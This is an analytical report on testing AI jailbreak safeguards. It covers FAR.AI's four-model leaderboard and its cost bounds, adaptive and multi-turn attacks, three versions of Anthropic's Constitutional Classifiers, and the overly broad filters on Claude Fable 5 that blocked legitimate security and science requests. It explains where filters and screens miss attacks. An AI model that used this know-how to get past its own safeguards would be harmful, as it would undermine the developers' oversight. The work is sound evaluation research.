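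## Safeguards that held in tests and failed against determined users

Before releasing a model, a developer has test results but no record of real misuse to check assumptions against. Like mock attacks on nuclear plants, these tests cover only the kind of attacker their designers assumed, and the people who later attack the model may be more skilled or more patient than the testers.

### Who moves first

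Image recognition researchers met this problem years before chatbots. An adversarial example is an input an attacker designs to make a model err, and by 2018 many papers had proposed defences. Most dealt with tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that these papers mostly studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem.

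Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a boxing match and has to get the video past an automated copyright detector. The viewers want the stream and will tolerate an obviously altered picture, so a defence that withstands only invisible changes assumes an attacker much weaker than the real one. Designers can also overestimate attackers. Some researchers had worried about voice assistant commands hidden in innocent-sounding audio, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that the disguise matters only if someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. Otherwise, a defence against disguised commands guards against an attacker who gains nothing from the disguise.

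If attackers have to commit to a method before they see the defence, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train the model to handle them. Attackers who have seen the defence can fit their method to it, which leaves the defender no fixed set of samples to learn from. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that published defences did far worse against adaptive attackers than originally reported.

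### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, compared the safeguards of four companies' leading models in tests that ended in July 2026. The team gathered 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attempts (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

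The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyber attacks. Each field had 72 requests, and an attempt counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them (75%). Testing every attempt on every request would have taken too many resources, so each attempt was first tested on 8 requests per field. It was tested on 24 more if it worked on at least half of those, and on the full set only if it worked on half of the 24 as well.

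| Model | Harmful requests answered with no jailbreak (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

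For the first column of results, the team asked each question ten times in plain words and counted it as answered if the model complied even once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same, and even Grok 4.5 refused 96% of the questions all ten times. A developer who ran only this test would have thought the four models about equally safe.

Where jailbreaks could be found, skill made a large difference. Although the red-teamer had not tailored the attempts to any particular model, about 77% of them on Grok and 46% on Gemini were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random attempts. But the two kinds of search mostly succeeded on the same combinations of model and field. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five fields, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Low-effort random search is therefore a decent way to find a model's weak areas,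 but it badly understates how vulnerable the model is to an experienced attacker.

The counts are probably too low even for the attempts FAR.AI made. An automated grader scored the answers, and a hand check of 600 found that it missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so a perfect jailbreak would usually have scored below the threshold. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, and the grader's misses may be part of the reason. They probably don't explain the zeros for Claude and GPT in other fields, because the hand check included 200 answers from earlier versions of those two models and confirmed no successful jailbreaks.

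FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the results for Grok 4.5. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew out harmful information in every field, but in the full results, no attempt of either kind reached the 75% threshold for biology.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak nobody found

The averages of $58 and $278 are the fees for sending requests to the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. This average can't be calculated when no jailbreaks were found, so FAR.AI uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three.

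Suppose that a share x of all random attempts would turn out to be universal jailbreaks. If attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is (1 − x)^1000. This chance drops to 5% when

x ≈ 3/1,000 = 0.3%.

If 1,000 attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such attempts would succeed. An attacker drawing attempts at random would then need at least 333 on average to succeed once. FAR.AI multiplies this number by the cost of testing each attempt to get a lower bound of about $14,200 on the cost of a successful attack.

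The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, and a lucky attacker may spend less. If 0.3% of attempts succeed, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. The bound also depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Twice as many failed attempts would roughly double it without any change to the model. FAR.AI gives the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as for every field on the two stronger models, which suggests that it reflects the limit of what the search could detect rather than each model's strength.

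The assumption that the attempts are independent is also doubtful, because they all came from the same 67 building blocks. If a developer has defended against those, the first thousand attempts would all fail and so would the next thousand, but an attempt built from something else might work on the first try.

The estimated cost of jailbreaking the weaker models depends heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that cyber attacks were Grok's weakest field, at $24 for a jailbreak. An appendix to the technical report estimates the cost for an attacker who wants just one jailbreak and checks that it is reliable. On that estimate, a cyber jailbreak costs $206, the most of the four fields in which Grok failed. Without a quick first screening of candidates, it would cost $954, about forty times the lowest estimate. The order of the four models stayed the same under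 every change of method that Timm and colleagues tried, so it deserves more trust than the dollar amounts.

### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI left out every method that adjusts an attack according to the model's responses, as an adaptive attacker would. Adaptive search was practical for a few requests but not for thousands of combinations. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attempts stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with no recorded failures. It also gave the defenders the advantage that Gilmer and colleagues described, because the attackers chose all 1,500 attempts before seeing any answers.

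FAR.AI ran the same fixed set of attempts on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and found no universal jailbreak. But CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose experts can adapt their attacks as they go, found one within hours of testing. That account is second-hand, and OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI began its tests at the end of June. For GPT-5.6 Sol, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that produced help with cyber attacks. These two reports don't contradict FAR.AI's result, but they make it risky to assume that a model with no jailbreaks on a fixed test will hold up against determined attackers.

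AISI measures a safeguard's strength by how long an expert needs to defeat it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of the institute's team, said the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Both models date from 2024–2025, so they are older than the models FAR.AI tested.

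AISI reports longer times only for certain models and certain kinds of harmful request. A developer that focuses on one field can publish an impressive figure for it while the rest of the model remains easy to break. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In the figures Davies presented, scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He credited the improvement in resistance to companies' investment in safeguards.

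The protection that seven hours provides is hard to judge, because a novice might need far longer than an expert or never succeed. But for anyone who can hire an expert or copy an expert's published work, the delay is small compared with the months a serious weapons project would take. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour (an invented rate), seven hours cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. The two figures concern different models, so the comparison can't show that the bound is wrong. It does illustrate why developers worried about skilled people shouldn't rely on a bound for someone who draws attempts at random.

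Cisco's test of July 2026 also suggests that persistence helps attackers. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained information about biological weapons. The highest success rate was 88%, which was not typical. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits when customers doubt that a model's own safeguards are enough.

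Cisco's result looks worse for Claude than FAR.AI's, but a model can give one harmful answer in a long conversation and still be far from having a universal jailbreak. That one answer does mean the model is not "fully resistant". Full resistance is a worst-case target with no limit on the attacker, so it would be surprising if any public model met it.

Scores from Cisco's public leaderboard are more informative because they compare the same model under two levels of persistence. *Cisco LLM Security Leaderboard*, a personal blog post by pinishv, reports that GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 against attacks in a single message and 75.3 against attacks spread over several. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97.8 and 88.8. The models are half a point apart on single-message attacks and 13.5 points apart on the longer ones, so a buyer who saw only the single-message scores would have missed nearly all of the difference.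 iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* relays a similar finding from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which every leading model should meet. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds can reliably produce usable help in the five fields. The standard is stricter than an average-case target because it assumes a deliberate attempt to break the safeguard. It is still far below a worst-case target for skilled attackers, because the assumed attacker can combine public methods but doesn't learn from failure. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the standard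 deliberately leaves out adaptive attacks and that any deployed model ought to meet it.

FAR.AI based its standard on what other companies already do. Every defence needed to meet it is publicly documented and used by more than one developer, including classifiers of the kind Anthropic introduced in May 2025. That makes it hard for a company to claim that the standard is impossible or prohibitively expensive to meet. But current practice is no guide to how much protection is enough. If all the leading companies had weak safeguards, the standard would be weak too, and FAR.AI notes that a model can meet it without being secure.

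The standard also doesn't cover wrongful blocks. All 360 requests in the test are harmful, and FAR.AI tried to remove any with a plausible legitimate use. That was reasonable for measuring misses, because a refusal of an ambiguous request would be hard to score, but it also excluded the dual-use questions where wrongful blocks usually occur. The outside experts who reviewed the more technical half of the requests had some trouble separating harmful requests from dual-use ones in chemistry and explosives, where they disagreed about how harmful certain requests were.

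Every request in FAR.AI's test deserved a refusal, so a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would get a perfect score in chemistry. The results hint that models can reach a perfect score in different ways. When FAR.AI asked its questions plainly, Claude Fable 5's outer filters rejected every one before the model produced an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters rejected most requests about biology and cyber attacks but no more than 20% in the other three fields, and the model itself declined nearly all of the rest. Neither result is evidence of over-refusal, but a filter that catches every harmful request might be either very accurate or very broad, and FAR.AI's test can't show which.

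Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test covering weapons, terrorism and crime, measures both errors by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one and giving every model a risk score and an over-refusal score. *Fortress* describes models with low risk and high over-refusal as safer but overly cautious. Adding such pairs to FAR.AI's test would require harmless questions close to the harmful ones, such as those a toxicologist or a bomb-disposal instructor might ask. Without them, a company can improve its place on the leaderboard by blocking more legitimate work.

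### What a price tells a designer

The cost of breaking a safeguard is useful to a designer mainly in comparison with what an attacker would pay. A fraudster who expects to make $500 might well spend $58 or $278 on a jailbreak but not $14,200. Raising the cost from the lower figures to the highest should therefore discourage many people who attack for profit, but it would do less against someone intent on mass casualties. The hypothetical novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000 for the whole project and could afford the $14,200 jailbreak, though it would use up about half of that budget.

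FAR.AI's figures could be too low for such a person because they cover only the fees for using the model. Testing 333 attempts on eight requests each would mean sending nearly 2,700 harmful requests. If all were flagged and the company suspended accounts after three flags, the attacker would need almost 900 accounts. The figures also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. But they could be far too high for a skilled attacker who adapts, and if the person who finds a jailbreak shares it, they are certainly too high for everyone else who uses it.

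The price of breaking a model also has to be compared with the price of breaking other models, because an attacker who can use any of several models for a task needs only the one that is cheapest to break. If all four models FAR.AI tested could do the task, the lowest price is $58, for Grok 4.5. Making GPT-5.6 Sol ten times harder to break would not change that minimum. Fixing Grok 4.5 alone would raise it to $278, and raising it above $14,200 would require fixing Gemini 3.1 Pro as well.

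For some tasks, an attacker's easiest option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that low-skilled attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in 98–100% of attempts in every field tested, including biology. AISI found that this model and another open one perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On those figures, a safeguard on a leading closed model mainly restricts access to the last few months of progress in cyber capability. AISI's finding doesn't cover biology, where the gap may differ.

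A designer therefore needs to know the uplift a jailbroken model gives over the best alternative, which FAR.AI didn't measure. Timm and colleagues say they did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help. Their grading may even hide the difference between a jailbroken model and the alternatives. They based their marking guides for harmful answers on the output of a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a closed model could score as fully broken by repeating what an attacker could already get from an open one.

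The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much capability it adds beyond other available tools, the range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to find, and how easy it is to use. The score for added capability limits how much the other three can matter. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero on added capability, because criminals already sell that service. A price like FAR.AI's measures only how easy a jailbreak is to find.

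A company could misuse this reasoning to justify leaving its own safeguards alone because a rival's are weaker. If every company did so, the lowest price of a successful attack would never rise, which is a good reason to set a minimum standard for all of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that a strong safeguard still has some value while weaker models exist, because an attacker who has to try several models may give up or attract attention.

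Designers who use these prices have to keep them up to date. Expert-guided attempts found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while safeguards in the other fields stayed about as weak or got weaker. A later version, Grok 4.7, ranks third on F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, two places above Claude Opus 5. F5, a security vendor, uses a different test, so its ranking doesn't prove that the weaknesses FAR.AI found are gone. But a developer that relaxed its own safeguards because Grok was cheap to break in July would need to check whether it still is.

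## Constitutional Classifiers: three versions of one filter compared

FAR.AI's test couldn't show whether a filter that blocks every harmful question is very accurate or just very broad. That requires knowing both how often the filter lets harmful requests through and how often it refuses legitimate ones. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published both figures for several versions of a filter called Constitutional Classifiers. An early prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The version of early 2025 raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and the system of January 2026 refuses about 0.05% of requests. These figures measure different things, and a fairer comparison shows a smaller reduction in the burden on legitimate users.

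### Moving a threshold or improving the classifier

A classifier gives each request or answer a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, and all the pairs form the classifier's trade-off curve. The same classifier at two thresholds could be both the example filter that caught 95% of malicious requests and the broader one that caught 99% but wrongly blocked ten times as many harmless requests.

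A better classifier shifts the whole trade-off curve between catching malicious requests and wrongly blocking harmless ones. It might catch as many malicious requests as the broader filter with no more wrongful blocks than the original one. Alternatively, the developer could keep the catch rate at 95% and reduce wrongful blocks. A fall in refusals alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier has improved, because someone may just have raised the threshold for blocking.

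### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts topics into harmful and harmless. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless ones include school chemistry and common medicines. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model without safety training write requests and answers on both kinds of topic. They then used software to translate and reword these examples and to put some into the style of known jailbreaks. They trained the classifiers on the results, so they could cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples.

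In the original design, an input classifier checks the request and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. If the score crosses the threshold, the answer stops partway through, but some harmful content can reach the user first. This happened 117 times in a test with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

The rules about harmless topics also improved security. Sharma and colleagues set limits on wrongful blocks of ordinary conversations, then chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible within those limits. A classifier that can't recognise harmless chemistry gives it high scores, which forces the developer to raise the threshold and let more attacks through. Adding examples of harmless topics improved robustness by over 40%. Larger classifiers, more training examples and more varied rewording also generally raised the catch rate at a fixed rate of wrongful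 blocks, which is direct evidence that developers can improve the trade-off between the two.

### The prototype and the version of early 2025

The prototype refused 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because its designers put robustness first. They offered outside red-teamers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is cautious. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

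Nine reports did answer more than six questions to that standard. Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to argue that partial success is much less useful for a long project. In their example, a weapons project has 50 steps and a novice with an unprotected model has a 95% chance of completing each one, so the chance of completing them all is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Based on the best red-teamer's results, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers has a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one, and that a partial answer lowers the chance of completing the step to 50%. The average chance per step is then 77%, and 0.77^50 is about two in a million. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the calculation doesn't allow for a novice asking again after a failed step.

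The team then trained improved classifiers covering the same fields as the prototype. These refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through a smaller share of the attacks collected from the red-teamers. Both error rates fell, as they should if the curve has shifted. However, those attacks were designed to beat the prototype, so the test didn't include anyone adapting to the new version.

The 0.38-point figure comes from another version, which guards only against chemical weapons, so part of the fall from 44% is due to covering one field instead of four. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, 0.38 points is about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that this increase was not statistically significant, and the true increase could be zero or considerably more than 0.38 points. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It stopped over 95% of a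 large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused only 14% of them.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model guarded by the new technique answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The challenge drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

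The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. But the challenge lasted only a week, and the breakthroughs came at the end.

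### Three changes in the 2026 system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three changes to the design. The first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores an answer together with the request that led to it. An answer that looks innocent on its own may be plainly harmful when read with the request.

The second change was a cheap first screen that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the larger classifier clears most of them. In the final system, the screen escalates about 5.5% of traffic, or roughly 110 exchanges for every one the system refuses. But the larger classifier can't correct the screen's misses, because it never receives those exchanges.

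The third change was to use the model's internal signals. As a model writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns them into an estimated probability of harm using the formula

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w a list of weights learned from examples, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe's score is averaged over neighbouring pieces of text so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a block. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one typical model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per piece of text, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

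In the final system, the probe screens exchanges first. For escalated exchanges, the system averages the probe's score with the larger classifier's. The scores of the probe and an ordinary classifier differ more than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each can catch some attacks the other misses. On stored jailbreak attempts, the combination let fewer attacks through than either did alone, at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.

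The paper compares the designs on cost and on two kinds of error, blocking harmless requests and letting attacks through. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight harmful questions, the attack gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team requests | Ordinary requests refused |
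|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved both the vulnerability rate and refusals of legitimate requests, but cost 50% more to run. The two-stage design then cut the running cost by about four-fifths and left both error rates almost unchanged.

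Adding the probe lowered the vulnerability rate by another 42%, but refusals rose by 39%. For a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 5,000 wrongful blocks instead of 3,600. The final system still does better than the rebuilt 2025 design on all three measures, so the added refusals undid only part of an earlier improvement. The stored-attack results suggest that the probe improved the trade-off between robustness and refusals, and that the chosen threshold determines how strict the final system is. A higher threshold could probably have kept refusals at 0.036%, but the table doesn't show how much that would have reduced robustness.

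### An 87% drop or a 32% drop

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's figure of 0.38 percentage points in early 2025. The drop is 32% when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the rebuilt 2025 design.

The 0.38 points are the difference between the model's refusal rates with and without classifiers, measured on a sample of conversations. The 0.05% is the share of requests that the new system flagged. If a conversation contains ten requests and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a refusal, about 0.5% of conversations will include one. The difference in units could therefore account for much of the apparent improvement. The flag rate also includes correct blocks, so it slightly overstates the burden on harmless users, although Anthropic describes it as the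 refusal rate on harmless requests.

The table is a better comparison, but its rows also differ in more than design. The final refusal rate comes from running the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025. Traffic changes over time and between models, which could explain some of the rise from 0.036% to 0.050%.

Anthropic also changed the rules for red-teamers before testing the two-stage design. It raised the top reward to $35,000, gave testers practice questions and free access, and replaced four of the eight target questions. Better pay and practice should help testers find more vulnerabilities. But free access may encourage careless attempts, which lower the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand requests without making the filter any stronger. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

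The vulnerability rate for the final system is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage design, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and would find one or none about 48% of the time, so the apparent gain from the probe could easily be luck. If it were as vulnerable as the rebuilt 2025 design, they would find an average of 3.7, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. An improvement over the 2025 design is therefore likely but not certain. These calculations treat attempts as independent and the earlier rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater. The reduction in compute is the most reliable result in the table because it doesn't depend on rare discoveries.

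### What hours of red-teaming prove

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. In the 2025 public challenge, participants found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, testers would find none in 1,736 hours about 63% of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that the 2026 system is harder to break. Testers also found none in 4,720 hours on the prototype, which would still happen about 28% of the time at the challenge's rate.

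The same number of hours can also produce different results depending on how they are divided among people. A thousand people who each try for an hour may all give up at the same early obstacle, while one person who works for months can build on what failed. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each on the prototype and 11 in the challenge, both less than the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. The totals are estimates from usage logs. Sharma and colleagues calibrated theirs with participants' own reports, which they warn may be too high.

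The hours show that casual attempts rarely succeed, which is useful if most would-be attackers are casual, but they are much weaker evidence about experts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The table doesn't include this finding, and in it the two-stage design looks slightly stronger than the earlier exchange classifier.

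UK AISI has also reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, probably the 2025 generation, since AISI identifies the defence by its record in the 3,700-hour challenge. AISI says this kind of attack is difficult to stop with defences that examine one interaction at a time. A better classifier won't necessarily solve the problem, so there is reason to watch for accounts that trigger many flags, as Anthropic has proposed for responding to real attackers.

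Anthropic designed the filter, chose the questions, set the rewards and published the results. It relies on the filter, so it had reason to look for weaknesses, but it also had an interest in reporting good results. Outside groups, including AISI and FAR.AI, have also attacked various versions. FAR.AI later failed to find a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. That evidence is more independent, but it concerns a different model and attackers who didn't adapt.

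A successful jailbreak may also produce worse answers than the unprotected model would. Anthropic found that some jailbreaking methods cut a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as little as 32%. Other methods lowered the score less, and a determined attacker would look for those, so a designer shouldn't rely on the loss of quality as a second line of defence.

### Refusals concentrated among scientists

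A refusal rate averaged over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If requests about sensitive science make up 1% of traffic and receive all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the filter blocks 5% of them. The chemical-weapons classifiers of 2025, for example, wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

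Real users' chemistry questions fell between these extremes. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, the model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38-point rise on general traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed catch rate, larger classifiers generally wrongly blocked fewer test questions, so better classifiers can help specialists too.

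The probe may be worse for legitimate researchers. When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Two filters can therefore refuse ordinary conversations at the same rate while one blocks more legitimate research. A developer can also deliberately give up accuracy by choosing a wide safety margin, as Anthropic did with the broader filters on Claude Fable 5.

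## Claude Fable 5: a launch with filters known to be too broad

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, knowing that the model's filters would block many harmless requests. A small group of vetted partners received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Requests about cybersecurity or biology that triggered a classifier normally went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

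### Why Anthropic chose a wide margin

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. It expected the blocks to frustrate users and accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The alternative, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to hold the model back for weeks or months until the filters were better.

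The margin's width therefore depended on Anthropic's schedule as well as its view of the attackers. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and planned to work on precision afterwards. A developer that feared the same attackers but had a more accurate classifier would have blocked fewer harmless requests.

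A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour, and Anthropic argues that a minor one will often reach only requests that the filter was blocking as a precaution. Widening the margin does little against a universal jailbreak, which unblocks the dangerous requests as well.

Fallbacks help justify a wide margin. Suppose that stopping a malicious request prevents $1,000 of expected harm. If a wrongful block costs $1, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. A fallback that reduces that cost to 10 cents would lower the threshold to about 0.01% if blocking still prevented the same harm. The actual reduction is smaller because blocking then prevents only the harm Fable would have added beyond the weaker model's answer.

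Developers using Anthropic's API had no automatic fallback by default, so a flagged request failed unless they had arranged for a retry. In the chat apps, a wrongful block can also affect later messages. According to Anthropic's help pages, the conversation stays on Opus after a fallback until the user switches back, and the filter may then trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation.

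### Four categories of cyber request

Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories, according to how much they offer attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's filter was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing code that exploits a flaw, as part of an authorized security test | Block everything until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
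| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging a program | Allow, apart from mistakes and requests caught in the safety margin |

High-risk dual use covers the daily work of people whom companies hire to attack their own systems. Anthropic says they differ from criminals in who they are and what authorization they have. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't confirm identity or authorization, so the filter was meant to stop both groups.

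Searching for software vulnerabilities falls into two of the categories. Anthropic treats it as low-risk when other widely available models could find the same vulnerability and as high-risk when they couldn't. This rule follows from the idea of uplift, but it is hard for a filter to apply because nobody knows how obscure a vulnerability is until someone finds it. The dividing line also moves as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would add nothing because every scanner detects the flaw.

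Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in response to a US government order of June 12, then brought it back on July 1 with an improved classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, benign tasks the company had meant to allow.

### What the filters cost

Anthropic's main figure for the burden on users was the share of sessions with fallbacks, which was under 5%, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* by the technology research firm Forrester. The figure includes both correct and wrongful blocks, and it doesn't show which users received them.

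Suppose that 40,000 of a million sessions, or 4%, involve a fallback. If people who work in security or biology account for 50,000 of the sessions and 30,000 of the fallbacks, the filter interrupts 60% of their sessions and about 1% of everyone else's. Anthropic could accurately report "under 5%" whether the fallbacks were concentrated like this or spread evenly across all users. The numbers in this example are invented, but some concentration is certain because the classifiers flag particular subjects.

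Counting sessions also makes the burden look smaller than counting people would. If every session had an independent 4% chance of a fallback, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 56% chance of at least one. A filter that triggered in 4% of sessions could therefore affect most users each month.

In a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.59% on Anthropic's chat service, compared with 1.54% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the figures show that the model itself seldom over-refuses but don't measure the effect of the filters that users were complaining about.

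Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards overly broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, though the same question soon got a normal answer. The newsletter judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

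The company's later documents support the complaints about security work. When it revised the filter in September, it listed secure coding, patching known vulnerabilities and responding to security incidents among the defensive tasks it now blocked less often.

The safeguards also had drawbacks for customers who never triggered a filter. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days, and Forrester notes that this overrode earlier agreements not to keep some customers' data. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data, would log any human access and would delete nearly all of it after 30 days. Stored traffic can reveal attacks spread over many requests, which a filter that examines one exchange at a time may miss. But a company that had agreed to use Claude only if Anthropic kept none of its data lost that protection for all its requests, including harmless ones.

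Anthropic also moved staff from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers who worked on the safeguards. It didn't say which teams lost people or what work they put aside, so outsiders can't judge whether the move took effort away from other protections.

### The safeguard users could not see

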